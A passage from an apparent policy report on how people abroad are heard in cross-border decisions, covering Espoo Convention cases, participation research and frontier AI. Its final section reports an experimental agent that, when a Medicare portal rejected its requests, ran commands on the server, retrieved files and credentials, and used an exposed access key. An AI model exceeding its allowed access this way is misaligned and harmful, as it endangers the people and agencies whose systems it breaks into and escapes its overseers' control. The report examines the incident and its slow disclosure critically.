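In November 2022 Ukraine and Romania finally signed an agreement on how to apply the treaty. It covers notification, access to documents, informing the public and monitoring, according to Environment-People-Law, a Ukrainian environmental law group. By then Russia's invasion had made the Danube a vital route for Ukrainian grain. In February 2023 Ukraine announced that it had deepened the channel to 6.5 metres, and Romania protested again. That May, Ukraine sent Romania the assessment documents for a new version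 of the project, and Romania consulted its public on them. The Ukrainian port authority's *Report on the Public Discussion of the planned activity* (2023) followed in November.

Romanians therefore got to comment on a full assessment 19 years after the dredging began. In September 2023 the Committee acknowledged that the war made the treaty harder to apply, but concluded that Ukraine was still in breach.

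### Belarus's reactors at Ostrovets

Belarus built a two-reactor nuclear power station at Ostrovets, less than 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Lithuania complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011, objecting to the site and arguing that Belarus had not consulted Lithuanians properly or answered their questions. Belarus began building the first reactor in November 2013, while the complaint was still open.

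In June 2014 the member governments found that Belarus had broken the treaty and asked it to cooperate with Lithuania and seek an independent assessment from the International Atomic Energy Agency (Mitev 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). Belarus had breached four articles, according to a later statement by Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*. According to the same statement, the next meeting, in Minsk in June 2017, ended without new decisions on the Ostrovets plant or any other case.

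In February 2019 the governments again considered the plant's location. They found that Belarus's assessment mentioned other sites and the criteria for choosing between them, but did not contain enough information to justify selecting Ostrovets (Charter 97, *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*). Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied that the treaty contains no test of "sufficiency", and that the Committee had never explained what was missing.

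Belarus was right that the treaty doesn't specify how much detail an assessment needs. But the Lithuanians' main objection was to the site, and they could hardly contest it without knowing why Belarus preferred it to the alternatives. A list of rejected sites with no comparison would satisfy the treaty's wording but give the public almost nothing to comment on.

The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020 and the second in 2023. On 11 December 2020, just over five weeks after the first reactor was connected to the grid, member governments confirmed the breach again, according to Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations*, from Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, reports that they confirmed it once more in December 2023 and also found Belarus's national law in breach.

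Belarus never moved the plant. Lithuania used the 2019 decision to defend its refusal to buy the plant's electricity, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*. Lithuania's political pressure may also have helped persuade Belarus to let European nuclear regulators review the plant's safety tests in 2018. But the first finding came three years after the complaint, when the reactor was already under construction.

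### Complaints from the public under the Aarhus Convention

Ostrovets also led to complaints under a related treaty, the Aarhus Convention of 1998. It gives members of the public the right to get environmental information, take part in decisions and challenge them in court, wherever they live and whatever their citizenship. People and campaign groups can complain directly to its compliance committee, which they can't do under the Espoo Convention.

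Lithuania's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Meeting of Parties to Aarhus Convention recognizes that Belarus continues to violate* that in September 2017 the convention's members found for the third time that Belarus had broken the treaty over the plant. In the ministry's view, neither Belarusians nor Lithuanians had been able to take part in the decisions.

Belarus later closed down Ecohome, an environmental group that had campaigned against the plant. The parties to the Aarhus Convention responded in 2021 by agreeing to suspend some of Belarus's privileges under the treaty, and Belarus withdrew the next year. Aarhus gave people more direct rights than the Espoo Convention did, but it couldn't protect them from a government willing to dissolve their organisation and leave the treaty.

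### Hinkley Point C

Britain approved a new nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, on England's south-west coast, on 19 March 2013. It had not notified its neighbours in the usual way because it had judged a severe accident so improbable that the plant was not likely to cause significant harm abroad. Hinkley Point is about 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to the energy news site Energy Voice.

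The campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment complained to the Implementation Committee. The Committee first reported a "profound suspicion" of a breach, then found in 2016 that Britain had not met its obligations (Phoblacht, *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law*, 2016).

The dispute was over the meaning of "likely". Suppose a reactor has one chance in a million each year of an accident that spreads fallout abroad. Over 60 years, two such reactors would have about one chance in 8,000 of such an accident. Few people would call that likely, and Britain relied on this ordinary meaning. But the Committee's view, stated in an earlier case, is that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". A one-in-8,000 chance of a disaster can't be excluded, so on that reading Britain should have notified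 its neighbours.

When the Irish heritage body An Taisce challenged the approval, an English appeal court agreed with the British government in 2014 that officials could disregard remote possibilities. The court's reading is closer to the everyday meaning of "likely", but the Committee's fits the treaty's purpose better, since people want to hear about nuclear risks mainly because a rare accident could be so severe. Notifying a dozen governments about every reactor takes time and translation, but the expense is small compared with the cost of a nuclear power station.

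UNECE asked Britain to consider halting further work at Hinkley Point, according to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. SimplySwitch, a price-comparison service, quotes a passage in which the Committee also recommended that Britain discuss with other countries whether notification would still be useful. The governments did not endorse the Committee's draft recommendations at the Minsk meeting in June 2017.

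The following month Britain's business and energy department, BEIS, wrote to the German environment ministry (*Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations*, 2017). BEIS denied any breach but sent up-to-date environmental information and gave Germany 12 weeks to comment. It promised to publish a summary of the responses with a reply to any substantial issues, and to consider how its regulators might deal with any significant harm that scientific evidence revealed.

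This was a genuine offer of a hearing and a reasoned answer, but it came more than four years after the planning decision and ten months after the government's final go-ahead. Nobody in Germany could realistically expect the comments to stop or move the plant, and construction continued. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) grouped Hinkley with Ostrovets and Ukraine's ageing reactors as cases where poor consultation had left neighbouring governments and citizens with little chance to influence decisions.

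The complaint may have had more effect on later projects. According to the same letter, British planning officials had contacted Germany about a proposed nuclear plant at Wylfa in Wales before the developer applied for permission. Britain also promised to tell Germany about any application for a material change to Hinkley, even if it expected no significant harm. In 2017 the Aarhus members separately found that Britain had not given the German public a reasonable chance to learn about Hinkley and take part.

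### Keeping old reactors running

In December 2010, Ukraine extended the licences of two ageing reactors at its Rivne plant by 20 years without a cross-border assessment. Ecoclub, a Ukrainian environmental group, reported this to the Implementation Committee in 2011, and the Committee opened its own case.

In 2014 the governments accepted the Committee's view that the treaty covered the extension and that Ukraine had broken the treaty. This had not been obvious, because Ukraine was not building a new plant. The treaty applies to a "proposed activity", which includes a major change to an existing one. Running a reactor for another 20 years adds 20 years of accident risk and waste, and parts of the reactor age.

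Many other European reactors were approaching the end of their planned lives, so governments wanted clearer rules. They drafted non-binding guidance and adopted it in December 2020. It describes several situations that amount to a life extension, such as when a time-limited licence expires and the operator wants to keep operating the reactor. The European Union's highest court had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, when it held that Belgium should have assessed a ten-year extension and upgrade of two reactors at Doel before approving it.

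Ukraine did start consulting its neighbours about Rivne, where the reactors kept running throughout. But in August 2023 Austria wrote to Ukraine that it did not consider the consultations complete, because it had not yet received Ukraine's final decision. Most of the states consulted about extensions at the South Ukraine and Zaporizhzhia plants were also still waiting for final decisions. Ukraine had a good excuse for some of the delay, because Russian forces had occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022.

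The Netherlands is a more hopeful case, because it came to consult other countries more widely about extending the life of its Borssele reactor. In 2012, it notified the neighbouring Belgian region of Flanders and some municipalities of a proposed extension, but not the national authorities in Belgium or Germany. The Committee closed the case without finding a breach, noting that Germany had known of the plan and had not thought it needed to use the treaty's procedure for states that were not notified. For a further extension beyond 2033, the Netherlands consulted ten countries at the first stage, when it was still deciding what the assessment should cover.

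| Project | Who complained | Finding | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystroe canal | Romania, 2004 | Harm likely, 2006; Ukraine in breach, 2008, and still in breach in 2023 | Ukraine used the first phase and delayed the second; new assessment in 2023 |
| Ostrovets reactors | Lithuania, 2011 | Belarus in breach, 2014 and 2019; governments confirmed this in 2020 and 2023 | Built on the original site; running since 2020 |
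| Hinkley Point C | Friends of the Irish Environment, 2013 | Committee found Britain in breach, 2016; governments did not endorse this in 2017 | Construction continued; Britain invited late comments |
| Rivne life extension | Ecoclub, 2011 | Ukraine in breach, 2014 | Reactors kept running; Ukraine started a late consultation |

### The cases nobody complains about

None of these complaints stopped a project or moved it to another site. But most procedures never reach the Committee, and those that do are ones where something has gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how the treaty normally works. In one early reporting round, 24 countries listed cross-border assessments they had taken part in (UNECE 2008). Such lists probably miss some cases, because dozens of regional and local authorities may handle them in a single country.

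Defenders of the treaty can reasonably argue that it achieves most in these ordinary cases, whose successes would not appear in the compliance files. An official who receives a notification can phone her counterpart, ask for a missing study and settle a problem before it becomes public. A developer who knows that foreign experts will read the assessment may also choose a better site or fit better filters from the start.

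Critics reply that a lack of complaints may only mean that people didn't get a fair chance to object. The member governments' own reviews partly support this. In a decision on these reviews, UNECE (2008) asked for agreements between countries to deal with differences over language, deadlines, fees, the timing of public comment and what to do when nobody answers a notification. Governments also disagreed about basic terms such as "significant" impact, "major change" and "reasonable alternatives".

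Countries followed the instruction to consult "without undue delay" in very different ways. According to UNECE (2004), Slovakia started consultations immediately after notification, Germany preferred to wait until the affected state had commented on the documents, and Sweden consulted foreign governments at the same time as its own authorities. France reported that consultations could occasionally last two years. These reviews are about two decades old, and countries have since signed agreements and gained experience. But some problems have lasted, as Ukraine's neighbours were still waiting for final decisions in 2023.

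Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about each other's faults. A country with its own reactors near a border may not want to set a demanding precedent, and a minister may not want to disrupt a trade negotiation by complaining about a neighbour's landfill. Because only governments can file formal complaints, a government's silence is weak evidence that the people at risk were satisfied.

Both sides could be right about different borders. Notification may work well between the Netherlands and Belgium, where officials know each other and speak the same languages, and badly between Lithuania and Belarus. We can't tell from the compliance files how common each kind of case is. To find out, researchers would need to sample ordinary procedures and compare each project before and after the foreign comments.

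### Objections that changed something

Foreign objections have changed some European projects, but the best-known cases involved pressure from outside the Espoo Convention. One concerned Turów, a Polish open-cast coal mine beside the Czech and German borders, which Czech villagers feared would drain their wells. Poland extended the mine's licence in 2020 after a cross-border assessment, and the Czech government sued in the European Union's highest court the next year.

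The court ordered Poland to stop mining while the case continued, and fined it €500,000 a day when it did not. In February 2022 the two governments settled. Poland agreed to pay €45 million, finish an underground barrier to protect the groundwater, build an earth bank against dust and noise, and share its monitoring data. The mine stayed open, but the villagers gained some protection and their region received some money. Unlike the court, the Implementation Committee cannot impose fines.

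Austria had a different kind of leverage over Temelín, a Czech nuclear power station about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. Austrian protesters blockaded border crossings in 2000 as the plant was about to start up. The Czech Republic was also applying to join the European Union, and Austria, as a member, could block its entry. Under agreements in 2000 and 2001, the Czechs carried out an environmental assessment and committed to dealing with a list of specific safety concerns, but they did not close the plant.

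As with the nuclear tests, the deciding government made concessions when its neighbours could damage its interests and it could still keep most of what it wanted. The Espoo procedure gives neighbours information they can use to seek concessions, but not the leverage to win them. Lithuania had the information and a formal finding, but Belarus had little to lose by ignoring the finding, and moving a half-built reactor would have been a far larger concession than building a bank of earth.

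### Border security and the cases of 2025 and 2026

In April 2023 Belarus filed a complaint of its own about the barrier Poland had built through the Białowieża Forest, a protected ancient woodland on their border. Poland had built it after Belarus helped thousands of migrants reach the border, which the European Union regarded as a deliberate attack on its security. Poland answered that the treaty did not cover the barrier and that, even if it did, national security took precedence under Article 2(8).

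The Committee completed its findings on Poland in 2025. In June 2026 the European Union told a UNECE working group that it fully supported Poland's border defences and that Article 2(8) covered such projects.

The European Union's reading of Article 2(8) is generous. The article protects national laws that keep certain information secret for commercial or national security reasons, but it doesn't exempt security projects from the whole procedure. Poland could have withheld details of its cameras and patrols and still discussed how wolves and lynx would cross the border. However, a government would understandably not want to consult a hostile neighbour about a fence meant to keep that neighbour out. If other states adopt the European Union's reading, they could use it to avoid notification for almost anything they call a matter of security.

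Two other sets of findings were close to publication in late 2025, according to UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the thirteenth meeting* (2025). One concerned life extensions for 32 French reactors, starting with the first unit at Tricastin in southern France. This case could matter more than Rivne, because France has by far the most reactors in Europe. The other concerned a Ukrainian gold mine at Muzhiyevo, near the Hungarian border. The Committee had already concluded in 2023 that Ukraine was in breach there, because it lacked evidence that Ukraine had discussed the possible harm with Hungary.

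Member governments can decide whether to endorse the findings at their next meeting, scheduled for 1–4 December 2026 in Geneva.

### Countries that cannot join

The Espoo Convention began as a regional treaty. In 2001 its members adopted an amendment to let any United Nations member state apply to join, but they can't consider an application from outside the region until every party to the treaty at that time has accepted the amendment. By June 2026 Armenia and the United Kingdom still had not accepted it, and the European Union again asked both to finish the process before the December meeting.

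Southeast Asia has no binding equivalent. Its governments signed a regional agreement in 1985 that included environmental assessment and duties to neighbours, but it never came into force. A 2002 agreement deals with smoke from forest fires. The closest substitute is the 1995 Mekong Agreement between Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, which requires a government to consult the others before it builds a dam on the main river. It gives them no veto either, and it covers only the use of the river.

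Laos put its Xayaburi dam through this process in 2010. Cambodia and Vietnam, downstream, worried about fish and sediment and asked for more time and study. Laos went ahead in 2012 without their agreement, but the developer redesigned the dam to let more fish and sediment through, at a reported cost of about $400 million. Critics doubt that the changes work well enough. Foreign donors and scientists, as well as the neighbours, had pressed for them. Even so, a treaty weaker than the Espoo Convention produced a larger documented change than was seen in any of the four European cases in the table.

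## Studies that compare many cases of public participation

Researchers have collected hundreds of published case studies and scored them all in the same way to try to learn whether being heard usually changes a decision. The Espoo compliance files and a single success such as the redesigned dam at Xayaburi can't show this. The main collections cover environmental decisions in rich democracies, such as where to put a landfill or how to restore a river.

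Researchers call this method a case survey. They read a written account of each case, answer a standard list of questions about it, and score each answer. With enough cases, they can compare one kind of process with another.

### The 239 American cases

*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000) draws on a collection of 239 case studies of American decisions made since 1970. Beierle and his colleagues screened more than 1,800 case studies from journals, books, dissertations and government reports, and kept only those with enough detail to score. The coders rated more than 100 attributes of each case, usually as low, medium or high, and left out ratings that were little better than guesses.

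Pairs of coders practised on the same cases until they agreed on two-thirds of the scores. After that, one person usually coded each case alone. Two-thirds is the customary standard but not a demanding one, because two people assigning ratings at random, in the proportions that Beierle reported for the quality of decisions, would agree about half the time.

Beierle had enough information to rate the quality of the decision in 172 cases, and 117 (68 per cent) scored high. The coders looked for eight signs of quality. A case could score high because the decision cost less than the likely alternative, because the participants thought it was better, or because they supplied information that the agency lacked. At Fernald, a contaminated nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, the Department of Energy credited a citizens' task force with a clean-up plan that saved more than $2 billion. But only 18 cases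 had any score for cost-effectiveness, and in 72 of the 172 the overall rating depended on a single sign.

A high score for quality also doesn't mean that participants influenced the decision. The coders rated 69 of the 172 cases only on what participants had contributed, such as facts, analysis or new ideas. An agency could welcome such contributions and still do what it had planned.

The results varied with the type of process:

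| Type of process | Cases rated | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public meetings, hearings and workshops | 30 | 53% | 33% |
| Advisory committees that did not seek consensus | 41 | 63% | 24% |
| Advisory committees that sought consensus | 54 | 69% | 17% |
| Negotiation and mediation | 47 | 81% | 4% |

At most of the public meetings, officials explained their plans and listened to opinions but made little commitment to share the decision. In negotiations, participants made agreements that bound their own organisations, sometimes in return for the agency's firm promise to act. The ranking therefore fits the idea that power over the outcome matters. But Beierle pointed out that the consensus processes also tended to last longer, have more money and attract more committed people, any of which could have improved the results.

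Two of his cases show the difference between being heard and having influence. At the Lipari Landfill in New Jersey in the early 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency held public meetings about the clean-up but tightly controlled what people could discuss. Residents had little technical help, felt "ignorant and overwhelmed", and contributed almost nothing to the decision. In New Bedford, Massachusetts, people had argued for years about whether to burn contaminated material. A forum of residents and officials then worked towards consensus, and the residents hired their own technical adviser and took part in the analysis. The forum settled the dispute with a plan that also took account of the town's economic recovery.

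### Who was left out

The coders mainly recorded what a process did for the people who took part. In *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, Beierle and Cayford (2001) used the same 239 cases to examine how well people who did not take part were represented, consulted and informed. Participants resembled the wider public in income, education and similar respects in only about a quarter of the cases with enough information. Fewer than half included any attempt to consult people outside the group. Negotiation and mediation did best for participants but worst at keeping outsiders informed, with effective outreach in only 15 per cent of cases.

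Beierle and Cayford found that in 36 per cent of the 73 cases where a consensus-seeking process resolved a conflict, it did so partly by excluding someone, losing dissenters along the way or avoiding a difficult issue. Many of the other accounts did not contain enough detail to tell whether this had happened. Among all the cases with enough detail, the share was three-quarters.

Excluded people sometimes fought back. Near Rochester, New York, an 11-person task force agreed on a plan to control the local deer population, and the state adopted it. Opponents protested at the press conference and obtained a court order that delayed the plan, and someone left fake pipe bombs at two households that supported it. In another case, oil companies, environmental groups and regulators negotiated national rules for cleaner petrol. Motorists, who would have to pay for the petrol, had no part in the talks,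 and they furiously attacked the rules at a hearing in Milwaukee.

*Democracy in Practice*, Beierle and Cayford's 2002 book on the same cases, again found that intensive problem-solving worked best. It also named the participants' motivation and the agency's responsiveness as key factors. In 2008, an expert panel of the US National Academies reviewed the wider research and concluded that participation usually improves decisions and makes them more legitimate when agencies do it well, but that a bad process can make matters worse. One of the panel's main recommendations was that an agency should commit to using what it hears, which it can't do if it has already made up its mind, however well it runs the meeting.

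### Power over the decision

A later team based at Leuphana University in Germany measured shared power more directly than the American coders did. Its *SCAPE database on participatory and non-participatory environmental decision-making* holds 305 cases from North America, Europe and Australasia up to 2014. Three people independently coded each case, and the researchers usually averaged their scores. The database includes decisions with little or no participation, so researchers can compare them with participatory ones, which Beierle's collection did not allow.

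The team separated three things that people often lump together: who took part, how intensively they discussed the issue, and how far the process let them shape and settle the decision, which the team called power delegation. The coders scored each decision from −4 to 4 by how much better or worse it would leave the environment than carrying on as before. A plan to restore a short stretch of the River Brent in London, which engineers had confined to a concrete channel, scored 2.6. It clearly improved the river but left much of it untouched.

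Jager, Newig and colleagues (2020) found in *Pathways to Implementation* that participation was generally associated with stronger environmental decisions, especially where discussion was intensive and participants had real decision-making power. In 2023, the team found that delegating power to participants was the most stable predictor of a strong decision, even after controlling for what the lead agency wanted.

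The effect of delegated power looks smaller and less certain in the newest analysis. Rose, Newig and Jager (2025), in *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?*, used 303 of the cases, 269 of which had enough data for the main calculations. The table shows how much a decision's score, on the scale from −4 to 4, is expected to change when a feature of the process rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between cases. The ranges come from two versions of the calculation.

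| Feature of the process | Change in the decision's score |
|---|---|
| Power delegated to participants | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| Intensity of discussion | 0.31 to 0.33 |
| Citizens represented | 0.03 |
| Agency chose the process to benefit the environment | 0.28 to 0.36 |

The estimated effect of delegating power is modest, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero. The estimated effect of citizens' presence is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which supports the old complaint that including people does little by itself. What the participants wanted did matter, since decisions were greener when environmental interests had more representation and less green when economic development interests did.

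Rose and colleagues also split the cases by how long the environmental problem would last. The figure for discussion was between 0.53 and 0.56 for lasting problems, such as nuclear waste, and 0.20 for shorter ones. The estimates for delegated power were similar in both groups but not statistically significant for lasting problems. Good discussion may therefore matter more than formal power when the harm is slow and hard to reverse. But coders judged the quality of the discussion from written accounts, whose writers may have remembered the meetings more favorably if they liked the final decision.

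People also sometimes ask for a decision that is worse for the environment. If residents won approval for a factory that brought jobs, they would have had a lot of influence but a poor environmental score. The Leuphana results are therefore indirect evidence about influence. They are most useful where the exposed people want less pollution or danger, as they usually do when the benefits go to other people.

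### Decisions on paper

Even a good agreement may not be carried out. Beierle cited research on environmental mediation that found an important gap between what the parties agreed to and what was implemented. He also cited work on regulations negotiated with interest groups, which found that later controversy often reopened the agreements. In a set of planning cases around the Great Lakes, he and a colleague found no consistent link between good participation and implementation.

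The Leuphana score has the same limitation. The coders estimated how a decision would affect the environment if officials carried it out, and Rose and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether the problem was solved or prevented. This is a serious gap for people who live with a hazard. An excellent safety agreement would have done little for the residents of Bhopal if the plant's refrigeration unit had stayed off.

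### Published cases and willing organisers

All these researchers relied on cases that somebody had chosen to write about. Suppose officials run 1,000 consultations, of which 400 succeed and 600 fail. If scholars write up 30 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, they will publish 120 successes and 60 failures. Two-thirds of the published cases will then be successes, which is about the share Beierle found, even though only 40 per cent of the consultations in this example succeeded.

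Beierle checked for this kind of bias by flagging 118 cases in which the author had chosen the case to illustrate success or failure, or had been closely involved in it. Of the flagged cases with a rating, 73 per cent scored high on the quality of the decision, compared with 68 per cent of the cases that seemed free of these problems, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about exaggeration by authors, but it doesn't cover consultations that nobody wrote up. Beierle also grouped cases chosen as failures with cases chosen as successes, so the two biases could have partly cancelled out.

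Comparisons between types of process are somewhat more reliable than the overall success rate. If scholars favour successes to the same degree for every type, a finding that negotiations work better than public meetings can still be right. But the people who organise a process also choose its form. An official may offer negotiations when the parties already seem close to a deal, and hold a public meeting when she expects a fight. She may also share power only over matters on which her agency doesn't much mind losing. In either case, the prospects of success would have affected how much power people got, as well as being affected by it.

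The Leuphana team dealt with part of this problem by scoring how far the agency had chosen its process for environmental reasons. That motive predicted the decision at least as well as delegated power did. The adjustment is useful, but it depends on what the case-study writers knew about the officials' motives, and it doesn't account for whether a deal was already likely. A much better test would assign similar decisions to different processes at random, but few agencies would accept that for a dam or a waste site.

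### How far the results reach abroad

Beierle included only decisions in the United States. The Leuphana collection includes local to international decisions, but 95 per cent of its cases were at the level of a region, such as a federal state, or below. About 15 were at higher levels, and some of those were purely national, so the overall results can't show how well participation works for people in another country.

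There are good reasons to expect participation to work less well for people abroad. Much of the bargaining in the American cases happened because the alternative was a lawsuit. Opponents of the deer plan could go to court, and angry motorists could threaten politicians at the next election. An agency has less reason to share power with people who can neither sue nor vote, unless they have the kind of allies inside the country that helped the Corsicans and Kazakhs. People abroad are also easier to leave out, and the American groups often failed to consult even their own neighbours.

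Foreign participants also seldom get delegated power. Rose and colleagues treat informing and consulting people as involving essentially no delegation, so comments under the Espoo Convention and the Marshallese petitions belong near the bottom of the scale of delegation, where these studies give the least reason to expect influence.

People in other countries may find it easier to supply information than to gain bargaining power. In the American collection, participants supplied facts that the agency would otherwise have lacked in 49 of the 58 cases that coders could assess on this point. A villager who knows which wells run dry in August can share that knowledge without having a vote. But she needs documents in a language she can read, early enough for her answer to affect the decision, and an official who will have her reply translated.

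Researchers could test this by sampling ordinary Espoo procedures from the formal notifications. They could record how many people abroad responded, in which languages, how many received an answer, and which comments changed the plans.

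## People outside the states that host frontier AI developers

Landfills, dams and reactors stay in one place, so officials can at least work out who lives nearby. A frontier AI model can affect people anywhere with an internet connection, but its developer answers mainly to its home government. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) argues that only a handful of actors have the energy, computing power, data, skilled people and money to develop frontier models. These actors are concentrated in the United States, China and Europe.

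Nearly 6 billion people, over 70 per cent of the world, live outside the places that host frontier AI developers. The United States, China, the European Union and Britain together have about 2.3 billion inhabitants. The distant population exposed to an American developer's risks is larger still, because about 96 per cent of people live outside the United States.

Many of their governments are also absent from the talks about AI. Stauffacher cites a United Nations advisory body, which found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Most of these countries are in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some have a lot at stake because they earn money from call centres, transcription and simple programming, which AI systems can already partly automate.

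### The breach of the Medicare portal

The best-documented case involving an outside country comes from Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental agent, an AI system that works through a task over many steps, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. OpenAI intended the agent to use only published statistics, according to a company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

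After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The portal rejected some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way to run commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records.

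After its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company, in July, OpenAI searched earlier training runs for similar behaviour and only then discovered the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament in November.

| Date in Australia (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
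|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
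| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions OpenAI in Sydney | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 144 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* put the delay in telling the government at 84 days, because it counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The exact figure matters less than how the delay was divided. OpenAI took about 54 days to notice what its agent had done, then about 29 more to tell Australia. Officials in Canberra took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office, and the government waited five more before telling the public.

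A legal duty to report would have shortened only the 29 days. OpenAI also needed better monitoring to find the breach sooner, and Australia needed a better way to receive the news. The company emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, which staff checked once a day, even though it had senior contacts in Australia. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report by the news aggregator HeadTopics. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach then.

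At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The first message was unreliable despite the delay. OpenAI told Services Australia in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Less than three weeks later, the company said in a public statement that the agent had retrieved credentials, among other things.

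The Australian government was also too quick to reassure people. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles initially said the agents' contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. The company said it was unclear how much of the information in that system outsiders should have been able to see.

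### How well Australia was heard

Australians had no notice in the sense used for the nuclear tests and Bhopal. Nobody told them beforehand that OpenAI would send an experimental agent to search their government's websites for answers, or what might go wrong. The September email reported an incident that had already happened.

They were heard afterwards, through their politicians. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman directly and raised the breach at the United Nations General Assembly, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee, but Kwon flew in from the United States. He gave a reasonably full answer, admitting the mistakes, explaining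 the delay and saying that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

Some evidence also suggests that the Australians influenced OpenAI. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies an affected organisation even before fully understanding what happened, and that OpenAI had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He linked this change to the company's experience in Australia. OpenAI's new precautions in training are harder to credit to the Australians, since the company had good reason to add them after the attack on Hugging Face.

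In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised to set up a local taskforce. According to HeadTopics, police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the direct effects minor, so the lack of compensation is easier to defend here than in most of the earlier cases.

Australia is a rich American ally with a signals intelligence agency, an AI safety institute and a prime minister whom Altman will speak to. Even so, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI says it has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in ways their users had not intended. Most of those incidents have had far less public scrutiny, so a small hospital or a poor country's ministry would probably fare worse than Australia did.

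Outsiders also depend on the developer to find these incidents. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised processors. Anthropic, another American developer, told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach of an Australian government site. Australian investigators can examine their own servers, but they can't repeat either search without the companies' records.

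### Where outsiders can take their concerns

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel can inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI.

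The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Governments chose Geneva for the first, in July 2026, and New York for the second, in 2027. A minister from a small island state can use the Dialogue to make a request to the United States or China, but neither country has to reply, and the Dialogue has no power to approve or stop a model.

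The panel could be more useful for giving notice, because it can tell every government about new kinds of risk at the same time. But a yearly summary is too slow to warn anyone about a particular model, and the experts would need unpublished test results from the developers to give such a warning. Stauffacher wants rich countries to pay for officials, researchers and campaigners from developing countries to take part in both bodies, including by keeping staff in Geneva. Without that money, the countries with the least influence elsewhere may also have little influence in these bodies.

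The Security Council, which heard a briefing on AI in September 2026, can make decisions that bind every member state. The United States and China can each veto them, so outsiders can't use the Council to force either country to do anything.

The European Union has more practical leverage, because developers want to sell to its 450 million people. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover and to restrict or recall a model.

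A person in Kenya has no rights under this system. She benefits if a developer makes its model safer everywhere to sell it in Europe, but the developer could instead make a separate European version. The law mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal model that nobody could buy, so a government with power only over sales might have had little control over it.

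National inquiries can get answers in public, as Australia's did, and let people raise risks that foreign developers would rather not discuss. At the Australian hearings, representatives of artists and media organisations also objected to AI companies training models on their work without permission. Annabelle Herd of the Australian Recording Industry Association warned that artists would become "roadkill". The government had already refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law for training and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An outside government could refuse on this issue because the companies were asking it to change its own law.

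### Requests for access

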